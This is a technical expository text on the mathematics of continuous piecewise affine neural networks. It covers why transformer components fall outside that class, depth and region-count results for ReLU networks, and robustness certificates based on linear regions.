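Attention scores are not piecewise affine, even before the softmax, because each is a product of two linear functions of the input. The softmax then applies exponentials and a division, and the resulting weights multiply values that also depend on the input.

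Take two tokens with one number each, and set all three matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

z₁ = (exp(x₁²) x₁ + exp(x₁x₂) x₂) / (exp(x₁²) + exp(x₁x₂)).

With x₂ = 0 this becomes x₁/(1 + exp(−x₁²)). Its slope changes continuously from ½ at x₁ = 0 to about 1.12 at x₁ = 1, so attention is not piecewise affine.

Attention also lacks a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Every CPWA function has one, because it is continuous and one of its finitely many pieces has the steepest slope. In the example, the slope of z₁ with respect to x₁ at x₁ = 0 is ½ + x₂²/4, which is 25.5 when x₂ = 10 and grows without limit as |x₂| increases.

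### Layer normalisation and RMSNorm

For a vector x with n entries, layer normalisation computes

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where μ is the mean of the n entries and σ² is their variance, (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)². RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ/√((1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε).

These formulas look like batch normalisation, but the statistics come from the entries of the vector, at test time as well as in training. The denominator therefore depends on the input.

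An input of two numbers is enough to show the effect. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the calculation is the same as for batch normalisation on a training batch of two images. If u = x₁ − x₂, the first output is again the S-shaped curve

u/√(u² + 4ε).

The curve's slope is 1/(2√ε) at u = 0 and falls continuously towards zero on both sides without reaching it, so no stretch of the curve is straight. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the output is about 0.845 at u = 0.01 and 0.998 at u = 0.1. On a large scale the curve looks like a step, and with ε = 0 it is undefined at u = 0.

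Layer normalisation simplifies in this way only for two numbers. For the inputs (1, t, −1 − t), whose mean is always zero, its first output with ε = 0 is √(3/(2 + 2t + 2t²)), which is curved in t. RMSNorm is curved even for two numbers, because with ε = 0 it sends every nonzero input to a circle of radius √2.

*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) excludes both normalisations from its piecewise affine model of a transformer for this reason. However, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that the division keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, even far from the data.

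### Smooth activations and gated units

GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smooth variants of the ReLU. GELU(t) = tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + exp(−t)).

| t | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 |

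Both approach the ReLU far from zero, but neither is affine on any interval. For GELU, the second derivative is (2 − t²) times the normal density, which is zero only at t = ±√2, so the slope changes everywhere else.

A gated unit multiplies two functions of the same input. SwiGLU, a common choice in language models, computes

W₃ (SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Replacing the SiLU with a ReLU does not make this piecewise affine. Each gated unit then has the form max(0, a(x))·b(x) with a and b affine, which is zero on one side of a flat boundary and generally quadratic on the other. If a and b are both equal to t, it is the squared ReLU, max(0, t)², which some models use as an activation in its own right.

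### Curves, polynomials and jumps

A layer can fail to be CPWA in three ways, and each leaves a different part of the definition intact.

| Type of failure | Examples | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth but curved | tanh, GELU, SiLU, softmax attention, layer normalisation with ε > 0 | Continuity |
| Piecewise polynomial | Squared ReLU, ReLU-gated units | Continuity and finitely many pieces |
| Piecewise affine with jumps | Step activations, rounding to finitely many levels, hard routing between linear experts with fixed gate weights | Finitely many convex pieces with an affine formula on each |

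In a piecewise polynomial network, the boundaries between regions are flat in the first layer but can curve in later layers. Suppose two first-layer units compute max(0, x₁)² and max(0, x₂)², and a unit in the next layer switches on when their sum exceeds 1. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the boundary is a quarter of the unit circle, and the region outside it is not convex. The slopes are also unbounded, since max(0, t)² has slope 2t for positive t.

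The output of a network with step activations is constant on each of finitely many convex pieces, but it can jump from one piece to the next. Huchette and colleagues group piecewise constant activations with piecewise linear ones because both behave linearly as long as the same units stay active. Proofs that need only finitely many convex pieces apply to both kinds, but proofs that compare outputs on the two sides of a boundary, or use a Lipschitz constant, do not carry over to step activations.

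Quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision, belongs in the third row only if it rounds values computed from the input. A 4-bit activation has at most 16 levels, and it jumps whenever its input passes from one level to the next. A rounding function with infinitely many levels would also violate the requirement of finitely many pieces. If we round only the trained weights, a ReLU network remains CPWA because the rounded weights are still constants.

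### Why mixture-of-experts routing fails twice

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward network with several, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, describe the usual top-k version. A router computes one affine score zᵢ(x) for each expert and selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer then returns

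y = Σ Gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), with Gᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and both sums run over the selected experts.

Selecting experts is enough to make the output jump, because when one expert replaces another at a tie, their gate weights are equal but their outputs usually are not. The gate weights also vary with the input inside each routing region, which makes the output curve there even if the experts are linear.

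A layer with one input t, three experts and k = 2 shows both effects. Let the scores be 0, t and −t, and let the experts return the constants 0, 1 and −1. For positive t, the router selects the first two experts and the output is 1/(1 + exp(−t)). For negative t, it selects the first and third, and the output is −1/(1 + exp(t)). The output is curved on both sides of zero and jumps from −½ to ½ at t = 0. Fixing both gate weights at ½ would remove the curvature but keep the jump, since the output would be −½ for negative t and ½ for positive t.

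With k = 1, the formula gives the single selected expert a weight of 1, so the layer is piecewise affine with jumps if the experts are ReLU networks. In some designs, the softmax runs over all the experts before the selection. The layer is then no longer piecewise affine, because the selected expert's weight depends on the input.

Su and colleagues count the linear regions of top-k layers by multiplying the number of possible expert combinations (28 when choosing two of eight) by a bound on the number of regions within each combination. They set the gate weights aside and argue that the routing partition is exact because softmax preserves the order of the scores. They are right about the partition, since each combination is active on a convex polyhedron whatever the gate weights are. But the output on that polyhedron is generally not affine, so the count applies to a layer with fixed gate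 weights. Their definition of a linear region also assumes a continuous function, and even a layer with fixed gate weights is generally discontinuous.

### Freezing the weights at one input

We can still extract an affine map from a transformer by running it on one input and recording every quantity that multiplies or divides something else. If we fix the attention weights pᵢⱼ at their recorded values, attention becomes a fixed weighted sum of the values, which are linear in X. If we also fix the denominator in each normalisation, the normalisation becomes affine, since the mean it subtracts is linear. A block with ReLU feed-forward layers is then CPWA. With SwiGLU, we must also fix one of the two factors in each product, such as SiLU(W₁x).

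The frozen map is guaranteed to equal the transformer only at the recorded input. In the two-token example with x₂ = 0, the first token's weight on itself is 0.731 at x₁ = 1, so the map frozen there is x₁ ↦ 0.731x₁. At x₁ = 2 it gives 1.46, whereas attention gives 1.96.

The true slope at x₁ = 1 is 1.12, so the frozen map has the wrong slope even there. The difference comes from the change in the attention weight, which freezing removes. In a ReLU network, by contrast, freezing the pattern of active units gives the correct values and slopes throughout a linear region. A frozen transformer can therefore show how the tokens add up to its output at one input, but it does not predict what happens when the input changes.

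### ReLU and sparsemax attention

Replacing softmax with ReLU removes the exponentials from attention but still leaves products of queries, keys and values. In *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline*, Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) analyse attention with weights max(0, qᵢ·kⱼ), which are not normalised to sum to 1. The queries, keys and values are affine functions of the input, so each score qᵢ·kⱼ is quadratic. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so the weights are piecewise quadratic, and multiplying them by the values raises the degree to three. ReLU attention is therefore a cubic spline, meaning a continuous function given by finitely many polynomials of degree at most 3.

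In the two-token example with x₂ = 0, the output is x₁³. The regions can also have curved sides. If the keys and queries include biases, a score can equal x₁x₂ − 1, which is zero along a hyperbola.

Adding residual connections and ReLU feed-forward layers does not raise the degree, but stacking blocks multiplies it. Lai and colleagues show that t blocks give a spline of degree at most 3ᵗ, a bound of 531,441 for 12 blocks. Their result excludes layer normalisation, which does not fit a polynomial framework. They also cite experiments in which ReLU attention performed about as well as softmax attention on language and vision tasks.

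Sparsemax, another replacement for softmax, returns the nonnegative weights summing to 1 that lie closest to the list of scores. These weights are a CPWA function of the scores. For two scores, the first weight is (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. In the same example, the output is the cubic (x₁ + x₁³)/2 for x₁ between −1 and 1, where both tokens have positive weight, and x₁ outside that interval, where one token has all the weight.

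Both versions are CPWA if only the queries vary. Lai and colleagues note that when the keys and values come from a separate sequence, ReLU attention is a linear spline in the sequence that supplies the queries. With the separate sequence fixed, each score is affine in the query and the values are constants. Softmax attention is still curved in this case because of its exponentials.

### Tropical models of transformers

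Some recent work analyses transformers with tropical geometry, a form of algebraic geometry in which taking a maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. A tropical polynomial is a maximum of affine functions, so it is CPWA. The difference of two tropical polynomials is also CPWA, and every ReLU network with one output can be written as such a difference.

Su and Liu bring attention into this setting by dividing the scores by a temperature τ and letting τ go to zero. Softmax then puts all its weight on the key with the highest score. They hold the keys fixed and vary a single query q, so key j wins on the set

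{q : q·kⱼ ≥ q·kₗ for every l},

which is a convex polyhedron. Without the fixed keys, the inequalities would be quadratic in the input and the regions would no longer be polyhedra in general.

If the values are fixed too, the output inside each polyhedron is the constant vⱼ, so zero-temperature attention is piecewise constant with jumps. To obtain a continuous function, Su and Liu introduce an auxiliary model in which each entry of a value has the form exp(ṽⱼ/τ), and take τ times the logarithm of the output. In the limit, this gives

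maxⱼ (q·kⱼ + ṽⱼ) − maxⱼ (q·kⱼ).

For a one-number query q with keys 1 and −1 and values 1 and 0, ordinary attention at τ = 1 returns the smooth curve 1/(1 + exp(−2q)). At zero temperature, it jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 0. The auxiliary model with ṽ = 1 and 0 gives the only CPWA function of the three. It is 0 up to q = −½, rises linearly to 1 at q = 0 and stays there.

Su and Liu count regions in a network built from the auxiliary attention, residual connections and ReLU feed-forward layers. With everything else fixed, the maximum number of regions grows as a power of the sequence length, with an exponent proportional to the number of blocks. They state that real attention is generally not affine on any open set, so this number is not a count of affine pieces in a working transformer.

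They also bound the distance between softmax attention and its zero-temperature limit. Suppose the winning key's score exceeds all others by at least δ, and let D be the largest distance between the winning value and any other. The output then differs from the winning value by at most

D(N − 1) exp(−δ/τ),

where N is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and δ/τ = 10, this is about 0.045D. But a weighted average of the values is never further than D from the winning one, so the bound carries information only if δ/τ exceeds ln(N − 1), about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. A head that spreads its weight over many tokens falls outside this range, and the theorem then says nothing useful about it.

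In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) accept that transformers are not CPWA and study how well transformers can approximate CPWA functions on a bounded set of inputs. Their blocks have ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation.

The construction relies on using the same numbers as scores and values. If attention puts all its weight on the highest score s, it returns s, so it computes a maximum. The output is continuous even though the weights jump, because tied tokens have the same value. Softmax approximates this if we multiply the scores by a large number λ. For the scores 1 and 0, the result is 1/(1 + exp(−λ)), which is 0.731 at λ = 1 and 0.993 at λ = 5.

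Three transformer blocks of this kind can approximate one maxout layer (a layer of maxima of affine functions). A feed-forward layer computes each token's contribution to the affine functions, one attention layer adds the contributions, and another takes the maxima. The approximation error falls in proportion to 1/λ. Since every CPWA function is a difference of two maxima of affine functions, Gu and colleagues conclude that a transformer can approximate any CPWA function as closely as desired.

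The number of blocks in their general theorem can be very large. For a function with two linear regions, on sequences of two tokens with two numbers each, the formula gives 1,533 blocks. This number is sufficient, but they don't claim it is necessary.

Gu and colleagues also give a lower bound on a transformer's number of linear regions that grows exponentially with depth. By their definition, an architecture has at least as many regions as any CPWA function it can approximate arbitrarily well on every bounded set. The count therefore measures approximation power rather than how the transformer divides its input space. For example, the smooth activation ln(1 + exp(λt))/λ approaches the ReLU as λ grows, so a network that uses it would count as having at least as many regions as a ReLU network of the same size, even though it is not affine anywhere.

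## What the piecewise affine form proves about expressivity, region counts and robustness

Gu and colleagues could approximate any CPWA function with a transformer because every such function can be built from maxima of affine functions. ReLU networks can compute these maxima exactly, so they can compute every CPWA function and no others. The piecewise affine form also limits how many regions a network of a given size can have, and it lets us calculate how far an input can move before the predicted class changes.

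### Every CPWA function is a maximum of minima

Suppose f is continuous on a convex set and equals, at every point, one of the affine functions g₁, …, gₙ. The max–min theorem, which Petersen and Zech prove in full, states that there are finitely many sets s₁, …, s_m of indices such that

f(x) = maxⱼ min_{i ∈ sⱼ} gᵢ(x) for every x in the set.

We can construct these index sets from f. For each point x, let f_x be the minimum of the affine functions whose value at x is at least f(x). One of them equals f at x, so f_x(x) = f(x). If no f_x exceeds f at any point, then f is the maximum of the functions f_x. There are at most 2ⁿ of these, because n affine functions have 2ⁿ subsets.

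We still need to show that f_x(y) ≤ f(y) for every other point y. One affine function g with g(x) ≥ f(x) and g(y) ≤ f(y) is enough, because the minimum that defines f_x then includes g. To find g, we follow the segment from y back to x. It consists of finitely many stretches, and f equals a single affine function on each. We start with the affine function of the stretch that ends at y, which equals f at y. At the far end of each later stretch, we keep the current candidate if it is at or above f there, and otherwise replace it with that stretch's affine function. The replacement is above the old candidate at the end of the stretch nearer x, and at or below it at the end nearer y. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the replacement stays at or below the old candidate all the way to y.

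The proof uses continuity when it compares the two candidates, because the affine function on a stretch must equal f at both ends of that stretch. Without continuity, the result can fail, as it does for the step function, which equals 0 or 1 at every point but is not a maximum of minima of the constants 0 and 1, because every such combination is constant. The proof also uses convexity of the domain, which keeps the segment from x to y inside it. On the non-convex domain made of the half-lines t ≤ −1 and t ≥ 1, the function that is 0 on the left and 1 on the right is continuous but is not a maximum of minima of 0 and 1.

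The tent max(0, min(t + 1, 1 − t)) has the affine functions 0, t + 1 and 1 − t. At t = 0 the tent has height 1, and t + 1 and 1 − t are the functions that reach this height. At t = 2 the tent is 0, and the functions that are at least 0 are 0 and t + 1. At t = −2 they are 0 and 1 − t. The theorem therefore gives

max( min(t + 1, 1 − t), min(0, t + 1), min(0, 1 − t) ).

Since t + 1 and 1 − t are never both negative, the larger of the last two minima is always 0, and the expression reduces to the original formula.

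### From maxima to networks

Since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v), one hidden layer of three units, two of which carry v, can compute the maximum of two numbers, and likewise the minimum. A network can find the maximum of n numbers in ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on. Using such networks to compute the maxima and minima in the max–min formula gives a ReLU network for every CPWA function. Petersen and Zech bound its number of weights by a multiple of d·n·2ⁿ and its depth by a multiple of n. These bounds are too large to guide network design, but much better ones exist in special cases. For two inputs, *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) gives a construction whose number of parameters is proportional to the number of pieces.

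A different formula makes the depth independent of n. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every CPWA function of d inputs is a finite sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 affine functions. A network can compute these maxima in parallel, so ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough, as Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee observed in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, that is 12 hidden layers.

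A network with one hidden layer cannot represent every continuous piecewise affine function of two inputs. For example, max(0, x₁, x₂) has kinks along three half-lines that meet at the origin, one of which is the left half of the horizontal axis. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's kink runs along a complete line. The change of slope across that line is the sum of the contributions from all units that share it, so it is the same everywhere along the line. A kink on the left half of the horizontal axis would therefore have to continue along the right half, where max(0, x₁, x₂) has no kink.

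### From logarithmic depth to two hidden layers

Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament has the minimum possible depth, so that no network with fewer than ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers computes the maximum of n numbers. Wang and Sun's theorem implies that any shallower network for the maximum would also reduce the depth needed for all other CPWA functions.

The conjecture is false. In *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025), Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, one fewer than the tournament needs. Rueß and colleagues raised this to twelve numbers in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (July 2026).

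They searched by computer over functions of the form "the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima", each of which takes two layers. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, they could average each candidate over all orderings and then check only inputs sorted by size. Sorting determines which number is larger in each pair, so finding the right combination of candidates reduces to a finite system of linear equations, which they solved with exact fractions. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently represented the maximum of eight numbers using a similar search, with 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns.

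*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) showed that two hidden layers are enough for every CPWA function, whatever the number of inputs.

| Construction | Hidden layers for the maximum of n numbers | Largest n with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout tournament | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | 4 |
| Bakaev and colleagues | ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 | 5 |
| Rueß and colleagues | ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 | 12 |
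| Brunck and colleagues | 2 | no limit |

The proof by Brunck and colleagues translates functions into shapes. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to the polytope spanned by their coefficient vectors, and the maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, with n corners. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to taking the convex hull of both shapes. One hidden layer can produce line segments and their sums, such as parallelograms and boxes. A second layer can then make a pyramid by taking the convex hull of a box and a point. Brunck and colleagues write the simplex as a signed combination of such pyramids and shapes of lower dimension. These lower-dimensional shapes reduce to maxima of fewer numbers, so the argument can repeat until none remain.

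The result is recent, but more than one preprint supports it. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) simplified the construction for the maximum and formalised it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Together with Wang and Sun's theorem, this construction implies the general result.

Some lower bounds on depth still hold because they apply only to networks with restricted weights. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the original conjecture for networks with integer weights. In *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (2025), Averkov, Hojny and Merkert showed that networks whose weights are finite decimal fractions need at least ⌈log₃(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers to compute max(0, x₁, …, xₙ). The two-layer networks avoid these limits by using weights such as 1/3, which is neither a finite decimal nor a finite binary fraction,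 so ordinary floating-point formats can't store these networks exactly.

Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025), in *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement*, show that if the functions inside the network may have kinks only where two inputs are equal, the depth must grow at least as fast as log log d, where d is the number of inputs. A two-layer network for many inputs must therefore create kinks elsewhere and cancel them in the output.

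Two layers can also require enormous width. For ten numbers, the tournament uses four hidden layers of at most 30 units, while Zimmermann's formulas give 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. This is the size of one construction, not a proven minimum, but it is smaller than what the general recursive construction produces for large inputs. Depth beyond two layers therefore adds no new functions, but it can greatly reduce the computation a function needs.

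### Counting regions: width and depth

With one hidden layer of N units, the regions are the cells into which N hyperplanes cut the space. Their number is at most

R(N, d) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of N. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The N − 1 earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into at most R(N − 1, d − 1) pieces, since it is a space of dimension d − 1. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

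R(N, d) = R(N − 1, d) + R(N − 1, d − 1),

and the sum above satisfies this rule. In the plane, two units give at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions and three units give 7, the numbers found earlier for the two-unit example and its extension. For a fixed number of inputs, the count grows only like a power of the width, Nᵈ.

Depth can do much better. Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio proved in 2014 that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. Petersen and Zech illustrate the mechanism with one input between 0 and 1 and the hat function

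h(t) = ReLU(2t) − ReLU(4t − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. It folds the interval in the middle and stretches it to its original length. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, both go to 0.6, and all later layers treat them identically. Whatever the rest of the network does on the interval therefore happens twice, the second time in mirror image.

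Applying h twice gives two teeth with four straight pieces, and applying it n times gives 2ⁿ pieces. Ten hidden layers of two units each, 20 units in total, therefore produce 1,024 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to compute the same function, because each unit adds at most one breakpoint.

There is also an upper limit, which Qi, Wei and colleagues prove in *Expressivity Saturation*. Along any straight line through the input space, a ReLU network with hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L units has at most

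(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ⋯ (n_L + 1)

affine pieces. On a stretch where the previous layer is affine, each pre-activation is affine too and crosses zero at most once, so n units cut the stretch into at most n + 1 parts. For three layers of 32 units the limit is 33³ = 35,937. This argument doesn't use continuity, and it applies equally to networks with step activations.

The number of pieces limits how well a network can approximate a curve. Over an interval of length ℓ, the best affine approximation to t² has a maximum error of ℓ²/8. If a function has p pieces between 0 and 1, at least one of them has length 1/p or more, so the error is at least 1/(8p²). A network with one hidden layer of 20 units has at most 21 pieces, so it misses t² by at least 0.00028 somewhere. The limit for ten layers of two units is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces, which would allow a much smaller error.

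### Typical networks have far fewer regions

The sawtooth needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that in randomly initialised networks, the number of regions along a line grows only in rough proportion to the total number of units. Petersen and Zech show two random networks with two inputs. The one with two hidden layers of ten units each has 114 regions, and the one with five hidden layers of five units each has 110.

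Their proof of a simplified version of the result explains why. A unit in a later layer creates a kink wherever the weighted sum of its inputs crosses the level set by its bias. A sum that changes slowly along a line cannot cross many levels many times. If the bias is random, a frequently crossed level is therefore unlikely to be the one that counts. Suppose each bias is uniform on an interval of length δ ≤ 1, and no weighted sum inside the network ever has a slope above C. Then the expected number of pieces along a segment of length 1 is at most

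1 + n₁ + (C/δ)(1 + (L − 1) ln(2w))(n₂ + … + n_L),

where w is the largest width. With C = δ = 1 and three layers of 32 units, this gives about 629, compared with the limit of 35,937.

The bound is useful only if C stays moderate. In the sawtooth network, the slope doubles with every layer, so C grows exponentially. This is why the network's exponential number of pieces does not contradict the theorem. Networks with steep internal functions could have many regions even with random biases.

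Even after training, networks can need far more units than the product formula's minimum. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal hidden layers to reproduce functions of one input with a known number of pieces, and required an error of at most 0.02 everywhere. By the product formula, 16 pieces need at least 5 units, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144. No network succeeded for 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 units. A single hidden layer of 16 units can represent a function with 16 pieces exactly, so the failures must come from the training procedure, not from what the networks can express.

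### Expressivity saturation

The main experiment in *Expressivity Saturation* measures how the number of regions after training depends on task difficulty. Qi and colleagues placed random points in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to predict the labels. They made the task harder by adding points while keeping the architecture and training procedure fixed. At various stages, they counted exactly how many regions intersected the square. Before training there were about 1,150. The table gives averages over five runs.

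| Training points | Regions after 10,000 epochs | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 41 |

The count first rises with the number of points and then falls far below its starting value. Qi and colleagues call this fall "expressivity saturation". With 10,000 points, the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary.

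They found a weaker effect with three inputs. For three layers of 32 units, the count was about 12,657 before training. After 100 epochs, it was 12,209 with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000.

The cause of the fall is less clear. Thousands of random labels in a small square have no pattern to learn, so a nearly constant output may be about as good as anything the optimiser can find. An equally hard task with structure might not have this effect, and Qi and colleagues describe random labels as a proxy for difficulty. The fall also depends on the optimiser. With 5,000 points, 10,000 epochs of Adam left 452 regions, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962, only about 16% below the starting value.

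The spread between runs may also be misleadingly small. Before training, the two-input counts differed by only a few regions from run to run, which would be surprising if the weights had been drawn independently. The runs may have started from nearly the same network, in which case we can learn little from them about other initialisations.

### How far an input can move before the class changes

Region counts describe the network as a whole, but a single region is enough for a guarantee about one input. Inside the region around x, the logits are Vz + a. If the network predicts class c at x, then class s overtakes it on a hyperplane, and the distance from x to that hyperplane is

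(z_c(x) − z_s(x)) / ‖v_c − v_s‖,

where v_c and v_s are the rows of V for the two classes. This is the logit gap divided by the rate at which the gap can shrink. Let d_D be the smallest of these distances over all other classes s.

The formula for the logits holds only inside the region, so we also need the distance to the region's edge. The pre-activation of hidden unit i is vᵢ·z + aᵢ throughout the region, and therefore the nearest edge is at distance

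d_B = minᵢ |vᵢ·x + aᵢ| / ‖vᵢ‖.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) combines the two distances. An input change smaller than min(d_B, d_D) cannot alter the predicted class. If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest decision boundary lies within the region, and d_D is exactly the size of the smallest change that reaches it. Finding this smallest change is NP-hard in general, but in this case it requires only V, a and the pre-activations at one input.

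In the two-unit example, the input (2, 1) lies in the wedge where both units are active. The logits there are 2x₁ − 1 = 3 and x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 = 4, so the network predicts the second class with a gap of 1. The rows of V are (2, 0) and (1, 3), and their difference (−1, 3) has length √10, so d_D = 1/√10, about 0.316. The pre-activations are 2 and 1, and both weight vectors have length √2, so the wedge's edges are at distances 1.414 and 0.707. Since d_D is smaller than both, it is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The nearest boundary point is (2.1, 0.7), where both logits equal 3.2.

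We can measure changes in other ways by using a different norm in the denominators. If we limit how much each coordinate may change, we divide by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. At (2, 1) this gives 1/4 for the decision boundary and 1/2 for the nearest edge, so the class stays the same as long as each coordinate changes by less than 1/4.

The certificate can also be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. The input (1, 0.9) lies in the same wedge with a larger gap of 1.7, and its true distance is 0.538. But the certificate is only 0.071, the distance to the line x₁ = x₂, where the second unit switches off. At (0, ½), both units are off, so the logits are constant and the region contains no decision boundary. Without the cap, we would wrongly conclude that the class never changes.

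| Input | d_D | d_B | Certified distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.538 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.538 |
| (0, ½) | none | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.707 |

In practice the cap is a serious problem. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein found that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for useful guarantees. They therefore changed the training objective to penalise training points that lie too close to a region's edge or to a decision boundary:

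max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances at which the penalties stop. The distance d_D is negative for misclassified points. In practice, the penalty is averaged over several nearby hyperplanes instead of only the closest one, so that each training step moves more of them.

With this training, they could compute the exact smallest change for as many as 99% of test points on one dataset. Their certificate was slightly weaker than those of competing methods. However, the new training objective also improved other certification methods, which work best when few units switch on or off near the input.

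The region-based certificate does not require continuity, because it covers only points in the region that contains x. If the network is continuous, we can also certify distances that cross edges. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two logits, which does not exist if the gap has jumps. For a CPWA function, K is the steepest slope of the gap in any region, and the gap cannot close within a distance of gap/K. In the two-unit example K = √10, so the certified distance at (1, 0.9) rises from 0.071 to the true value of 0.538. At (0, ½) it falls from 0.354 to 0.316, because K comes from a steep slope in another region. Finding the steepest region is impractical for large networks, and the usual substitute, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, can be far larger than K.

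## What continuity adds far from the origin

The Lipschitz constant also helps control how a piecewise affine network behaves as an input moves arbitrarily far from the origin. We can study this by fixing a nonzero input x and following the ray of inputs αx for α ≥ 0. If x is an image, α = 2 doubles every pixel value.

A network that is affine on each of finitely many convex regions covering the input space is affine far enough out along every ray. But the distance at which it becomes affine has no upper limit across rays, so we can infer little about any particular distant input. Continuity gives bounds that hold on all rays at once.

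### Every ray ends in one region

Suppose finitely many convex regions cover the input space and f is affine on each of them. The values of α for which αx lies in a given region form an interval, because the region is convex. The interval may be empty or a single point. Together, the intervals cover every α ≥ 0, and finitely many bounded intervals cannot do that. At least one of them is therefore unbounded, so from some α₀ on, the ray stays in one region. If V and a are the matrix and vector of that region, then

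f(αx) = αVx + a for all α ≥ α₀.

Hein and colleagues prove this ray lemma by contradiction. If the ray changed regions infinitely often, it would eventually return to a region it had left, which convexity rules out. They use the lemma to show that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray. An outer region is an unbounded region that contains all of some ray beyond a certain α.

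The proof doesn't assume that the function is continuous, or that its regions are closed or have flat sides. The lemma therefore also holds for networks with step activations and for hard routing between linear experts with fixed gate weights.

Convexity matters because a function that equals 0 for t from 0 to 1, 1 from 1 to 2, 0 from 2 to 3 and so on has only two pieces if we group the intervals by value, yet it alternates forever. Continuity could replace convexity. If f is continuous and equals one of n affine functions at every point, it can change from one to another along a ray only where the two agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so there are at most n(n − 1)/2 places where f can change.

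### Infinitely many pieces

With infinitely many pieces, the lemma fails even for continuous functions. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) proposes the triangle wave as an activation function. With a period of 4, the wave rises from −1 to 1 as t goes from −1 to 1, falls back to −1 at t = 3, and repeats. It is continuous and each piece is a closed interval of length 2, but its slope alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

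Meronen and colleagues want a network's uncertainty to return to its initial level away from the training data, and periodic activations make this possible. One such activation, the triangle wave, stays between −1 and 1, so a classifier with one hidden layer of these units has bounded logits. Its confidence therefore stays below some limit smaller than 1, however far away the input is.

The triangle wave is bounded, so its value divided by t tends to zero. For some other functions with infinitely many pieces, f(t)/t has no limit. For example, let f be 0 up to t = 1, then have slope 1 from 1 to 2, slope 0 from 2 to 4, slope 1 from 4 to 8, and so on. This function is continuous and never steeper than 1, but it equals 5 at both t = 8 and t = 16, and 21 at both t = 32 and t = 64, so f(t)/t keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

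### Late changes of region

Even with finitely many regions, a ray can take arbitrarily long to reach its outer region. The two-unit network from the first worked example has

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and z₂ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1.

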